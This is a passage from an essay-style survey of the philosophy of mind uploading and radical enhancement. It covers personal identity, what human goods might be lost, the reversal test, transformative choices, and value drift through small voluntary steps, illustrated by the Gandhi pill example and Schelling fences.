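Ernest Sosa imagined someone who loves cubes but doesn't care about six-sided solids with square faces. When they learn that these are the same thing, they should start caring about the solids, not stop caring about cubes. Likewise, if we learn that identity is unbranched continuity, we should value unbranched continuity. Weir answers with someone who values amethyst because they believe it prevents drunkenness. When they learn it is ordinary quartz, they can reasonably stop valuing it. Sosa also has to accept that a double upload is as bad as death.

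Mark Johnston thought that identity normally matters, but that in bizarre cases such as a double upload we can reasonably extend our self-concern to people who are not strictly us. Weir replies that this concedes Parfit's point in the kind of case that interests transhumanists. The reply is strong against anyone who plans to run several copies at once, but weaker against someone who uploads once and keeps any backups switched off, because that person never branches.

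David Lewis removed the ban on branching. He proposed that if you are going to split, there have been two people in your body all along, sharing every thought until the split, and both survive it. But suppose someone destroys Computer 2 soon after a double upload, so that one of the two people dies and the other lives on. Before the split, neither could want to be the one who survived, because they shared every thought. They could want only that someone continuous with them should live. Lewis conceded this, so his theory doesn't restore the ordinary wish to go on living oneself.

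Transhumanists could instead adopt the intuitive view, on which survival obviously matters. Then they need a reason to think that the person who wakes up would be them, and the best one available is Chalmers's argument from gradual uploading, which has the weaknesses already described. Weir doubts that superintelligent AI will find the answer, as some hope. On the intuitive view, your identity doesn't follow from any facts about your body or psychology, so an AI that knew all those facts still wouldn't know whether you had survived.

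Finally, proponents could stop claiming that we would survive uploading and recommend it as a way to continue our memories and projects. Weir thinks few people would want this. He would rather live on through having children and writing philosophy than leave behind replicas who aren't him. Those who do want it should prefer enhancements that change them as little as possible, which makes the programme far less radical. Proponents should also stop describing death as a great tragedy, since Parfit's own death seemed much less important to him once he described it as an end to certain causal connections.

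Weir has shown that a common sales pitch for uploading is inconsistent, but not that uploading is a worse way to survive than any other. If the revisionary view is true, it also applies to the person who will wake up in your bed tomorrow, who is connected to you only by the same kinds of continuity. Someone who decides for this reason that uploading isn't worth much should think the same of life-saving antibiotics, and few people would. If you became convinced tonight that there are no souls, you would probably still dread tomorrow's dental surgery as much as before, which suggests that your concern for yourself never depended on a theory. Sosa's cube therefore seems a better comparison than Weir's amethyst.

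### What people believe

Chalmers reports that in 2009 PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work, asked 931 professional philosophers whether teletransportation would be survival or death. PhilPapers repeated the question in 2020, added one about replacing the brain with a digital emulation, and published the answers in *Survey Results*. In 2025, McKenzie and colleagues asked practitioners of brain and body preservation whether emulation could really revive someone. All the figures include people who only leaned towards an answer.

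| Who | Question | Survival | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 931 philosophers, 2009 | Teletransportation | 38% | 31% |
| 1,575 philosophers, 2020 | Teletransportation | 35% | 40% |
| 1,016 philosophers, 2020 | Uploading | 27% | 54% |
| 22 preservation practitioners, 2025 | Emulation as revival | 73% | 23% |

Philosophers may not have changed their minds about teletransportation, even though the 2020 survey found more pessimism, because it covered a much broader group and counted skipped questions differently. Answers in both surveys probably depended heavily on people's theories of identity. In 2009, 67 per cent of those who held a psychological view said people survive teletransportation, compared with 12 per cent of those who held a biological view and 33 per cent of those who believed in a further fact.

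In the 2020 survey, fewer philosophers thought a person would survive uploading than teletransportation. One likely reason is doubt that an upload would be conscious. A teletransporter produces a living brain, whereas an emulation runs on a computer, and only a third of the philosophers who answered a question about consciousness in the same survey favoured functionalism. The uploading question also didn't say whether the replacement would be gradual, so the 54 per cent who answered "death" may include some selective optimists who imagined a scan.

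The practitioners are probably more hopeful than outsiders, but nearly a quarter of them leaned against counting emulation as revival. Cryonicists, who hope to be revived after being frozen, are divided too. According to McKenzie and colleagues, about half of those in an earlier survey felt that an emulation would be them in the ways that matter. *The Cryonics Survey of 2022, part 2* reports that 43 per cent of respondents claimed to care as much about themselves 200 years after a destructive upload as about themselves today. Its author found this baffling and asked whether they would be as willing to take a 1 per cent risk of dying now as to have the future upload take that risk.

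Asking the first uploads won't resolve the disagreement, just as it won't show whether they are conscious, and for the same reason. One of the practitioners pointed out that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about emulation would be enthusiastic too, while a faithful emulation of a sceptic might be distressed to find itself running on a computer.

Gäb (2023), in *Should You Upload Your Mind?*, thinks we may not yet be able to tell whether an upload would still be you. He cares about what he calls the minimal self, the fact that certain experiences are his, rather than about his body or memories. He can imagine having had another person's body, character and memories while still being himself. Either he will have the upload's experiences or he won't, and we have no theory of what makes the difference. He would still probably accept an upload on his deathbed, since he would have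 nothing to lose.

That reasoning doesn't apply to a healthy person who wants to upload to keep up with machines, because they would be risking the rest of their life. Even a dying person could lose something. McKenzie and colleagues warn that your mind could run on a system controlled by someone who doesn't care about your interests. You would suffer any mistreatment yourself if uploading works as its supporters hope, and another person would suffer it if the upload is somebody else.

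## What in human life might be lost?

Even if uploading or radical enhancement works, and the person who comes out of it is conscious and still you, your life could be worse than before because you lost something you valued. Critics worry about losing life in a body, love between people with similar limits, achievements that take effort, the shape that death gives a life, and understanding shared with other humans. The philosopher Nicholas Agar gives a general reason why some of these might disappear as a person's abilities grow.

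### Too much of a good thing

Agar rejects radical enhancement but favours moderate enhancement, which raises abilities to levels within or close to what humans can already reach. Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, reports that Agar's benchmarks for the human range are Albert Einstein's intellect, Usain Bolt's speed, and Jeanne Calment's lifespan of 122 years.

*The Objective and Anthropocentric Ideals of Enhancement* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2014) uses chess, an example borrowed from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, to explain the difference between external and internal goods. A strong player can win prize money, which is an external good because playing is only a means of getting it. The player also experiences planning an attack and thinking through an endgame, which are internal goods because they exist only in the playing.

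Agar attributes to Kurzweil, among others, an objective ideal of enhancement, which counts only external goods. On this ideal, more ability never makes anyone worse off, though each addition might help less than the last. Agar's own anthropocentric ideal also counts internal goods, some of which may be lost if ability rises too far. On this second ideal, an extra 100 IQ points might improve your life, but an extra 500 might make it worse.

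Agar (2014) writes in *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles* that there is nothing objectively inferior about being posthuman or being a chimpanzee. But he values his human attachments, and he thinks this makes it a mistake for him to become either one.

Agar sometimes applies this argument to the whole species. In a passage quoted by Philosophical Disquisitions (2011), he says that experiences "properly valued by members of one species" may have no value for another. Blackford doubts that humans share a rich enough set of values to support this, and notes that wanting to escape our limits may itself be a human value. Blackford seems right, and Agar's argument is more convincing when he addresses it to particular people who love particular things.

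### Bodies, friends and inside jokes

An upload might have no body, or only a simulated one. In *The Hungry Soul* (1994), the American physician and bioethicist Leon Kass describes how manners and hospitality turn the animal need to eat into something distinctively human. Engineers could give an upload a simulated stomach, an appetite and dinner guests. But if the guests could turn off their hunger, they would not need the food their host served. This would be a real but fairly small loss, and uploads could reduce it by agreeing to leave their hunger on. They would probably lose more if whoever paid for their computers decided that a detailed body was too expensive.

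Love may be harder to preserve. In her essay "Transcending Humanity" (1990), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum discusses the moment in the *Odyssey* when the goddess Calypso offers Odysseus an ageless, immortal life with her. He chooses to sail home to Penelope, who will grow old and die. Nussbaum thinks readers want him to go because the love they understand is between people who need each other, take risks for each other and have limited time. Homer's gods can't lose much, so their loves are light. Nussbaum thinks we should still fight illness and hunger and try to become more perceptive and generous, but that it makes little sense to want a good human life without the conditions that make it human.

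Some of those conditions are ordinary. Pessin (2026), a philosopher at the University of Denver, argues that friendship depends on human life being "slow and small". You can share an inside joke with a close friend but not with a million people, and you can only forgive someone you have known well enough to be hurt by. Weir quotes Kurzweil's promise that "We're going to be funnier" after merging with machines, but the friends you have now might not understand your jokes.

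Differences in speed would strain a marriage too. If your mind ran a thousand times faster than your spouse's, as Moravec's uploads could, a two-hour dinner would last 83 days for you. When your spouse paused for three seconds to choose a word, you would wait 50 minutes. You could slow yourself down for the evening, but your faster friends would live through nearly three months without you.

The main reply is Bostrom's (2008) *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*. He describes a posthuman who, at 170, feels stronger than ever, listens to music as far above Mozart as Mozart is above bad Muzak, and plays a new kind of game with friends that combines dance, humour and virtual reality. Bostrom assumes that posthumans would live in a society of their equals, so they wouldn't be lonely. He thinks most people could keep their commitments to others, perhaps more reliably than before, but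 accepts that a few could not, such as a man deeply devoted to a wife who desperately wants him to stay human.

But in Bostrom's story the losses start early. While your abilities are still within the normal human range, you stop spending weekends in the pub with old friends who talk about football, and find new friends who discuss things that now seem more important to you. Bostrom says that your life has improved "by any reasonable criteria", though the friends in the pub might disagree. People are sometimes right to outgrow friendships and sometimes regret it, and the person in the story can't notice if it was a mistake.

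Agar makes a similar point about books. We care about Jane Austen's novels because of what we learn from them about human beings, so someone who was no longer like her characters might have less reason to read her. Bostrom replies that people who learn to appreciate Schoenberg can still enjoy folk songs and birdsong. That is a good answer about pleasure, but an Austen reader also recognises herself in the characters, and being clever enough to enjoy simple things wouldn't restore that recognition.

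Parents could lose their children in the same way. Agar mentions John Wyndham's novel *The Midwich Cuckoos*, in which human parents can't relate to children whose minds are far beyond theirs. He doesn't object to children being born into a posthuman society, where their parents would be like them. Blackford worries that if humans and posthumans stopped feeling spontaneous empathy for each other, cooperation between them could break down.

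### Would unenhanced people matter less?

Agar also fears that ordinary people could lose their equal standing. If we could save only one from a burning building, most of us would save a person before a cat, because we think the person has a higher moral status. According to a review of his book *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014) in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Agar worries that radically enhanced people might have a higher status than ours, so everyone, including us, would be obliged to save them first. The reviewer replies that morally superior beings might well treat us better than we treat animals.

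Bostrom's *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) answers that one group can gain dignity without another losing it. He argues that our dignity depends on what we are and could become rather than on our origins, and that we might already look posthuman to a hunter-gatherer. Societies have gradually extended equal standing to people they once excluded, and he hopes they could do so again. This shows that humans and posthumans could respect each other, but not that the more powerful group would keep doing so.

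### Achievement when nothing needs doing

Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, stored 700,000 games and could evaluate 200 million positions a second. Agar imagines a chip in a player's head that provides the same abilities. The player could then compete with the machine on equal terms, but would never have had Kasparov's experience of becoming a great player over many years. If every player had the chip, Agar thinks the game would become pointless.

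A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that there would still be room for ingenuity unless the chip held every possible game, and that people clever enough to be bored by our hardest problems could find harder ones. Bostrom agrees, and adds that the more able people are, the more intellectual projects they can take on. He also thinks posthuman abilities would be like health, which is worth having however you got it, rather than like an Olympic medal, which is worth little if you cheated.

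They probably would be, but the value of what people do with those abilities may depend, like a medal's, on having earned it. A climber who wanted only to be at the summit would take a helicopter. Harder mountains would solve the problem only if the climber still had to do some of the climbing.

Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) considers this problem by imagining a world where technology can do everything better than people can. He thinks losing our jobs would be only the shallow part of the problem, because much of what we do outside work also has a practical aim. People exercise partly to get fit, but a drug could make them fit. Parents could leave bedtime to a machine that was better at calming their child. If someone continued to exercise for the pleasure of it, a drug could supply the pleasure too.

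He replies that people could still enjoy themselves, have rich experiences and do things for their own sake. They could also adopt artificial purposes. A golfer, for example, wants to get the ball into the hole, but only with a club, so dropping it in by hand wouldn't count. Other purposes would survive, he says, because they require a particular person. If your friend wants you to sing at her wedding, a better singer can't do it for you.

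These replies show that we could keep a good deal, including most of what amateurs enjoy about chess. They are less helpful to people who want to be needed. Chess players can agree to ignore computers, but if a nurse's patients would be better off with a machine, she can't recover her old purpose by ignoring it. Yet hardly anyone would want patients to suffer so that nurses could feel useful. Some of what makes our lives meaningful depends on other people's misfortunes, and it seems right to accept losing that part.

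### Does a life need an end?

Bernard Williams argued that an endless life would become unbearable. His 1973 essay "The Makropulos Case" discusses a play by Karel Čapek about Elina Makropulos, who has taken an elixir of life and been 42 years old for 300 years. She has become bored, cold and indifferent, and when she needs another dose she refuses it and dies.

Williams thought people want to go on living because of what he called categorical desires, such as wanting to finish a novel or see your children grow up. These desires give you a reason to be alive, whereas others, such as wanting dinner this evening, are conditional on being alive. He argued that an immortal life is worth wanting only if you are the one living it and it is suitably related to the aims you have now. If your character stays much the same, you will eventually have done everything that makes sense to someone like you,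 and your categorical desires will run out. If it keeps changing to make room for new desires, the later person's life may have little to do with anything you now want.

The second half of this dilemma is more interesting for uploading, because Moravec expected uploads to change how easily they got bored. But Williams thought that a lack of boredom, like boredom itself, can be a sign of not noticing enough. An upload that happily played the same game for a million years might have lost the ability to see that the game was repetitive.

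Williams's conclusion is probably too strong. Nobody knows how quickly interests run out, and some, such as friendship, music and food, seem to renew themselves. Gorman defends Williams against the charge that he holds immortal lives to a higher standard than mortal ones, but concludes that even the best version of Williams's argument shows less than Williams claimed. Some people with unusual psychological features might enjoy living forever, though no one has good reason to count on being one of them. Tsuruta, in *The Makropulos Case Reconsidered*, concludes that an immortal life can be desirable.

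Williams's argument is also about endless life, but anyone deciding whether to upload would be choosing a longer life. Elina's life had gone wrong by the time she was 342. Someone else's might stay good for 2,000 years, and they would be no worse off than the rest of us if they could then die. Bostrom points out that being able to live for a very long time is compatible with being able to die when you like. Williams's argument therefore gives uploads a strong reason to insist on a reliable way to end their lives, but a weaker reason to refuse the extra centuries.

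Kass thinks that extending life even modestly might be a mistake. In "L'Chaim and Its Limits" (2001), he asks whether professional tennis players would enjoy playing a quarter more tennis. He argues that knowing our time is limited makes us serious about using it, and that beauty and love move us partly because they will not last. He also argues that people who clung to life would leave less room for children and be less interested in being replaced by them. His tennis example seems to count against him, since many players dread retirement. His point about children is better, because it is about a loss to society that nobody would notice by asking whether they would like another decade.

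The philosopher Samuel Scheffler holds that a life that went on forever would not be a human life governed by human values. According to Blackford, the philosopher Niko Kolodny replies by asking why we shouldn't "chafe at being confined to the merely human". Nussbaum once argued that much of what we value depends on our being mortal, but later withdrew most of that claim. People who couldn't die could still suffer, fail, and lose each other's love, which may be enough to keep courage and devotion meaningful.

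### Testing the critics for bias

Perhaps the critics simply prefer what they are used to. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) gives evidence that people often do. Researchers asked two groups of Californian electricity customers, whose service differed in price and reliability, to choose between combinations of the two. About 60 per cent of each group chose the combination they already had, and fewer than 6 per cent chose the other group's.

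Bostrom and Ord propose a test for this bias. They ask anyone who thinks it would be bad to increase some quantity whether it would be good to reduce it. Anyone who rejects both changes is claiming that the present level is a local optimum, meaning that a small change either way would make things worse. Few of the possible levels can be local optima, so that person needs to explain why we happen to be at one.

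They apply this test to the length of human life. The President's Council on Bioethics, which Kass chaired, raised many doubts about extending healthy life in its report *Beyond Therapy*. It then wondered whether, by the same reasoning, people should reverse some of the thirty-year gain in average American lifespan over a century. It said it would not favour this, and dropped the subject. The test shows that the Council still needs to explain why the present length is better than both shorter and longer ones.

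There can be good answers to such a challenge. For example, making everyone four inches taller would bring no obvious benefit, and clothes, doors and vehicles are designed for people of our present height. The Council could likewise say that careers, marriages and pensions are designed for lives of about 80 years. Bostrom and Ord would reply that we would have to redesign them only once, and the gain would be permanent.

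The reversal test has a second version that deals with such costs. Suppose pollution is about to shorten everyone's life by thirty years, and a drug can add thirty. Nearly everyone would want the drug. Years later the pollution clears. If people keep taking the drug, they will live thirty years longer than we do now. Should they take up heavy smoking to prevent this? If not, it is hard to see why we shouldn't take the drug today.

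Agar escapes the first test because he doesn't think the present level is best. The three positions on lifespan are roughly these:

| | 30 years shorter | 30 years longer | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| President's Council | Worse | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Agar | Worse | Better | Worse |
| Bostrom | Worse | Better | Could be much better |

The reversal test challenges only the first row. Bostrom and Ord concede in a footnote that the test is less conclusive for very large changes, because an optimum is less surprising in a wide range of levels than in a narrow one. Agar claims that the best level lies in that wide range, above where we are and well below a thousand years.

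His reasons for putting it there are open to question. He expects people who live for centuries to forget who they were, and to avoid exotic travel and fast cars because they would have so many years to lose. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews calls this speculative and notes that young people already risk decades of life for fun.

Bostrom and Ord can also repeat the second test. After about thirty rounds of pollution and drugs, people would be living for nearly a thousand years, and there seems to be no round at which they should have taken up smoking. Agar would answer that a change can be bad even if no single step is alarming, as in gradual dementia, where losses build up unnoticed.

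Agar's deeper disagreement with Bostrom and Ord is that their test treats the goodness of a life as a single quantity that everyone could in principle measure. Bostrom and Ord imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, small-brained relatives of our ancestors, debating whether to become as intelligent as modern humans. The tribe couldn't have foreseen poetry or humour, and we are glad that our ancestors changed. On Agar's view, the tribe might still have been right to refuse, because the things they cared about would have disappeared, and we are judging the change as the people it produced.

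### Whose verdict counts?

The philosopher L. A. Paul has studied choices of this kind. *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* (Paul, 2019) begins with Dracula offering you a single chance to become a vampire. Your friends who have accepted say that you will love it, but that you can't understand what it is like until you have done it.

Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches you something you could learn only by having it and also changes what you care about most. For example, someone who has never seen colour could learn what blue looks like only by seeing it. Her main real example of a transformative experience is having a first child. The usual method of choosing is to estimate how good each possible future would be for you and how likely it is, then take the option with the best average. This method fails for transformative experiences. You can't estimate how good the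 new life would feel, because you have never felt anything like it. And if you would rate life as a vampire at –10 today and +10 afterwards, the method gives you no way to decide which number to use.

Bostrom thinks we should trust people who know more than we do. Able-bodied people often say they would rather die than be paralysed from the waist down, but most people who are paralysed this way find their lives worth living. In a study of 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98, about 41 per cent would not give up any of their remaining time for better health, and the people making decisions on the patients' behalf underestimated how much they wanted to live. Bostrom also thinks that musically gifted people are usually keener than others to become more musical. He argues that if people at the top of the human range want more, the benefits probably extend beyond that range.

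These are good reasons to distrust healthy young people's opinions about old age and disability. They are weaker evidence about uploading, because the people in these examples still had much the same brains and cared about much the same things as before. Radical enhancement might alter judgment itself. Agar illustrates this with the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens take over people's bodies and minds but leave their memories. The converted people feel no love or ambition, and they eagerly recommend the change to everyone else.

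Agar thinks the adult's verdict overrules the child's because children have less developed reason and generally want to grow up. An adult who doesn't expect to become posthuman has no similar reason to defer to a posthuman who would call Austen trivial. Bostrom uses the same comparison for the opposite purpose. Children can't understand why adults make such a fuss about romantic love, and perhaps we are like children compared with posthumans. Agar's reply works for people who have already decided, but it doesn't help someone who is unsure whether they want to become posthuman.

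Blackford suggests that we can only choose with the values we have now, though these usually include some willingness to let our values change. People accept that marriage or education will alter them in ways they can't foresee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* points out that love often changes people gradually, starting with a smile and a cup of coffee. Blackford thinks radical enhancement is too dramatic for this ordinary openness to settle whether to choose it, and so prefers to proceed by increments.

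No one person's verdict on the change seems to be enough. The person who exists before the change has to decide, since nobody else is there to do so. People who have already changed can tell that person useful facts, such as whether they are in pain, whether they still visit their parents, and whether they can still enjoy a novel. Their general enthusiasm deserves less weight, because the procedure may have produced it. Complaints would be more informative. If an upload said that its new life was empty, that would be worrying even if a thousand others were delighted, unless something had plainly gone wrong in that one case. The best witness would be someone who could return to their old abilities for a while and compare, though even they would be judging by altered values.

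### What people say they want

In November 2021 the Pew Research Center surveyed 10,260 American adults about brain chips that would let healthy people process information much faster and more accurately. Only 13 per cent thought that widespread use would be good for society, while 56 per cent thought it would be bad, and 78 per cent said they wouldn't want a chip themselves. But about three-quarters favoured implants that helped paralysed people to move. About six in ten said that chips for healthy people would be more acceptable if users could turn the effects on and off, which would partly solve Paul's problem.

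People are also cautious about long lives, although their answers depend heavily on the question. In a 2013 Pew survey, 56 per cent of American adults said they wouldn't want medical treatments that let them live to 120. Bostrom cites a survey in which only 27 per cent of people wanted to live to 100 or beyond. Later in that survey, 64 per cent said that living that long would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise and no smoking or alcohol. Bostrom suspects that the first question invited people to show they had accepted death, while the second felt more like a real choice. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 45 per cent of philosophers said they would choose immortality and 41 per cent said they wouldn't.

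There is much less evidence about uploading. In 2018 the psychologist Michael Laakasuo and colleagues published studies of more than 900 people's reactions to stories about it. People who knew more science fiction or were more anxious about death approved of it more, while people who were more easily disgusted by sexual matters condemned it more. The studies show which people find the idea more attractive, but not how many would agree to be uploaded. Answers might change quickly if the choice became real, especially if people who refused were falling behind those who accepted.

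## Can values be lost when every step is freely chosen?

Values can be lost this way because each step can change the standards by which a person judges the next one. Someone who would refuse a single operation that left them indifferent to their children might reach the same state through a hundred upgrades, agreeing to each without being tricked or forced. This is value drift, a gradual change in what a person or society cares about, which may lead to goals they would once have rejected. Everyone's values also drift as they grow up, so it isn't always bad.

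### How small changes add up

If each upgrade leaves your values 99 per cent like those you held the day before, by whatever measure you accept, then after n upgrades their likeness to your original values is 0.99ⁿ. Critics of Chalmers can make the same argument about Dave's brain, but the loss of values matters even if you are certainly the same person throughout.

| Likeness kept at each step | After 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
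|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Smaller steps help only if you don't take more of them. A thousand steps that each keep you 99.9 per cent the same would leave you about as changed as a hundred that each keep you 99 per cent the same. If you stayed 99 per cent the same each month, you would be only half like your original self after 69 months, or less than six years.

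The calculation assumes that no step undoes an earlier one. If each upgrade nudged your values in a random direction, the nudges would partly cancel, and after 100 you would typically be about ten nudges from where you started (the square root of 100). But the direction probably wouldn't be random, because people who bought upgrades to keep up with machines would keep choosing the same things, such as speed and an appetite for work, and those would keep pushing their values the same way.

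Values can be lost this way partly because each new self is compared only with the one before. A carpenter who cuts a hundred shelves, using each one as the template for the next, may find that the last doesn't fit, even though each looks the same as the one before it. Using the first shelf as the template every time prevents this. Someone who upgrades repeatedly could likewise compare each new self with the first, if they had a good record of it and still cared about matching it.

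### The pacifist and the pills

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky popularized a thought experiment about Gandhi. In the version in the online entry *preference stability*, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses because he expects that he would then commit murders, which he now thinks would be bad. The entry uses this example to explain why an AI that understood the results of changing its own goals would by default leave them alone. It also describes the possibility of a less capable agent that wants to keep its goals but can't tell which changes would preserve them. Anyone considering a brain upgrade is probably in that position.

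Scott Alexander (2012), in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, divides the pill into small doses. Each dose makes Gandhi 1 per cent less reluctant to murder and comes with $1 million, which he could give to charity. He accepts, because a Gandhi with 99 per cent of his old reluctance is still very peaceful. After careful thought, he might decide that he can safely take five.

But the 95 per cent Gandhi decides about the sixth pill, and he cares a little less about pacifism than the original did. If every Gandhi is comfortable with becoming 5 per cent more murderous than he already is, the 95 per cent Gandhi will go on to 90, and the 90 per cent Gandhi to 85. After 20 rounds he has $100 million and no objection to killing, although he never accepted more change than he was comfortable with at the time.

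When he chose to take five pills, he overlooked that he was also choosing who would decide about the sixth. If he can foresee that each later self will keep taking pills, he should refuse the first one, because it will lead him to lose all his pacifism. Refusing seems strange, since one pill would hardly affect what he does.

Alexander proposes fixing a stopping point in advance, which he calls a Schelling fence after the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people settle on an option because it stands out from the others. Gandhi could swear an oath to stop at five pills. If he didn't trust his oath, he could give his most valuable possessions to a friend, with instructions to destroy them if he took a sixth. The friend matters because the 95 per cent Gandhi will want to move the fence to 90.

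Alexander gives the example of a computer game he means to stop playing at midnight. At midnight, ten more minutes always seem worth it, and at 12:10 another ten seem just as worthwhile. He can stop only if he sees the choice as one between stopping at midnight and playing all night.

This remedy would be harder to use for enhancement. Gandhi can count his pills, but no instrument measures whether an implant has made someone 1 per cent less kind. The fence would have to depend on something people can observe, such as the number of upgrades in a decade or a year's trial before an upgrade becomes permanent. The friend would also have to stand up to someone much cleverer than the person who made the promise, who might argue very well for breaking it. Some of those arguments could be right, because the person knew less when they made the promise.

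### A love story with mixed reviews

*The Gentle Romance*, a January 2025 short story by Richard Ngo, follows a lonely programmer through a long series of such choices. At first he won't turn on the AI assistant in his glasses because he shudders at the idea of it watching him. He gives in because using a different AI for every app is annoying. He learns to read the assistant's messages as abstract images, then buys a program that predicts what he would think after more reflection, and then a scanner that reads his thoughts. These tools make him kinder to himself and help him make friends. He marries a woman called Elena, whose mind grows alongside his.

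He thinks for weeks before letting surgeons implant a device that can write memories into his brain. Later, when his brain has become the slowest part of him, he and Elena let their bodies die, and their minds merge into one. The merged person hesitates to join a large group mind because it looks like surrendering to conformity, but joins after deciding that the wish to be exceptional had only ever been a wish to belong. That may be a real insight, but it is also the kind of explanation a mind could find for giving up something it used to value.

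Early in the story, the assistant predicts that he will look back and love his present self, and at the end he does. But his younger self never gets to judge the group mind. Readers can judge it from roughly where he started, and they disagree. In comments published by Asimov Press, one calls the story "a horrifying future where humanity dies out, never realizing it until the end". Another finds it hopeful and likes how small each step is, although the destination is so alien. A third went from very slight repulsion to some understanding while reading, so even a few pages of small steps can change someone's opinion.

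### When is it growth?

The simplest test for a loss of values is whether the earlier self would approve of the result. Gandhi would not, so by this test the pills cause a loss. But the test also counts it as a loss when a committed racist stops being racist, because the racist wouldn't have approved of the change. In 2010 erratio, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, raised a similar problem by asking about mental illness. People with delusions believe them, so they may refuse a pill that would cure them.

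The later self's approval is no better a test, because the Gandhi who has taken all the pills is content. A stricter rule would require both selves to approve. It would allow a treatment that someone wants beforehand and is glad of afterwards, but it would rule out the racist's change of mind.

| Change | Earlier self | Later self | Most outsiders would say |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pacifist takes 100 pills | Opposed | Content | Loss |
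| A racist learns better | Opposed | Content | Growth |
| A patient chooses a treatment for compulsions | In favour | Content | Growth |
| A person buys an upgrade and finds life empty | In favour | Unhappy | Loss |

The pacifist and the racist have the same pattern of approval, so no rule based only on approval can distinguish them. Outsiders judge them differently because they think killing is wrong and racism rests on errors. Judging this way works when people agree about right and wrong, but they don't agree about whether joining a group mind would be good.

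Another approach is to look at how the values changed. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* asks what a person would want if they knew more, had more time to consider arguments and understood themselves better. For example, someone who wants revenge on a rival family might stop wanting it after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations. The racist's new values could pass this test because he could reach them by learning true things about other people, but Gandhi's couldn't because he learns nothing from the pills.

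An upgrade, however, might supply knowledge and alter the brain at the same time, and the two effects would be hard to separate. Armstrong (2013) warns about this in *Mahatma Armstrong*, where he imagines wanting to become more altruistic and improving himself step by step, until the seventh version of him values everything, even rocks. In the comments, Yudkowsky imagined an AI asking which step was the first forbidden one and what general rule forbade it. In another reader's reply, the man admits that he isn't clever enough to say and asks the AI to make him a little cleverer. The AI agrees, then asks him for a general rule for deciding which upgrades are safe.

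Readers also disagreed about how much the first self's horror should count. One compared the first self to an 18th-century man who opposes rights for black people because rights for women might come next. The man's horror at rights for women is no evidence against rights for black people, because he is wrong about both. The reader concluded that the first self should have no vote until he has gone through all the arguments. Another reader suggested simulating a debate between the first self and the seventh, and making the change only if the first was persuaded. But it would be hard to tell persuasion from hypnosis, especially if the seventh self considers hypnosis an acceptable way to talk to simpler minds.

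Armstrong proposed a different warning sign. If ten trillion different moral starting points led to only a thousand end points, he thought this would show that the process was flawed, because the outcome would depend more on the process than on people's original values. A reader replied that there may be fewer good answers than starting points. Both could be right in different cases, but if everyone who bought the same upgrade ended up with the same opinions, it would be sensible to investigate the upgrade first, particularly if those opinions suited the company that sold it.

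Two suggestions from the discussion seem practical. One is to allow only two or three steps before stopping to reconsider, which leaves room for growth but limits how far anyone can drift between checks. The other is to always keep the original self. An upload could do this literally by storing a copy of its original mind and running it now and then to ask its opinion. But the copy would also be a person, woken to judge someone who had become a stranger to it, and it wouldn't know anything that person had learned since the copy was made.

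### Which changes make someone seem like a different person?

Philosophers have often treated memory as the thing that makes someone the same person over time, but most people seem to give more weight to moral character. Strohminger and Nichols (2014), in *The essential moral self*, asked 209 Americans to imagine pills that each permanently removed one trait and changed nothing else. Participants rated how much each pill would change a person, from 0 per cent (no change) to 100 per cent (completely different). Moral traits averaged 61 per cent, personality traits such as shyness 52, desires 40, memories 39 and perception 38.

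The kind of memory mattered a lot. Forgetting how to ride a bicycle scored 20 per cent, while losing cherished memories of time with parents scored 53 per cent. Losing the ability to recognise celebrities scored 19 per cent, while losing the ability to recognise loved ones scored 69 per cent. In another of their experiments, 148 people read about a man who had part of his brain replaced after a car accident. They were more inclined to say he was no longer the same man if he had lost his conscience than if he had lost his memories or desires.

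People also think that good changes alter who someone is. In a third experiment, 79 participants imagined meeting a friend after 40 years apart. They thought that becoming cruel would alter the friend's true self by 71 per cent and becoming generous or honest by 61 per cent, far more than taking up classical music (36). So people who call someone "a different person" don't necessarily mean that anything has been lost. An upgrade that made everyone kinder might also make them seem like different people.

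These were imaginary cases, but Strohminger and Nichols found much the same in families. The Association for Psychological Science's *How Others See Our Identity Depends on Moral Traits, Not Memory* describes their study of 248 people, mostly spouses or partners of patients with Alzheimer's disease, frontotemporal dementia or ALS. Alzheimer's and frontotemporal dementia both affect the mind, and frontotemporal dementia often damages moral behaviour. ALS mainly affects movement. The relatives rated the patient's symptoms, how much the patient had changed on 30 traits, and whether the patient still seemed the same person underneath.

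Relatives thought frontotemporal dementia disrupted the patient's identity most and ALS least. Changes in moral traits strongly predicted the feeling that the patient was no longer the same person. Language loss had a weaker effect, and memory loss and depression had almost none. Relatives who thought the patient had become someone else also reported more damage to their relationship.

Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom object that this research confuses identity with similarity, as *The Moral Self and Moral Duties* explains. A woman who says that her husband isn't the man she married usually still thinks that he is her husband. The objection is good if the question is who survives, but it matters less for value drift, which is about what has changed and whether anyone should mind.

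The findings suggest that tests of an upload could easily measure the wrong thing. Memory is easy to score, so a company could show that its upload remembered every birthday, while the upload's family noticed that it had stopped caring how they were. Relatives would therefore be valuable witnesses, but less so if they were upgrading too, as Elena was, because their own standards would be changing.

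### What brain implants have done to people

Doctors already change people's brains with a device they can adjust. In deep brain stimulation (DBS), surgeons place electrodes deep in the brain, and a unit in the chest sends current through them. DBS reduces the tremor and stiffness of Parkinson's disease, and doctors also use it experimentally for some mental illnesses. About a tenth of patients in two studies feared it might change their personality, according to *Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Its Earlier Use for Parkinson’s Disease*.

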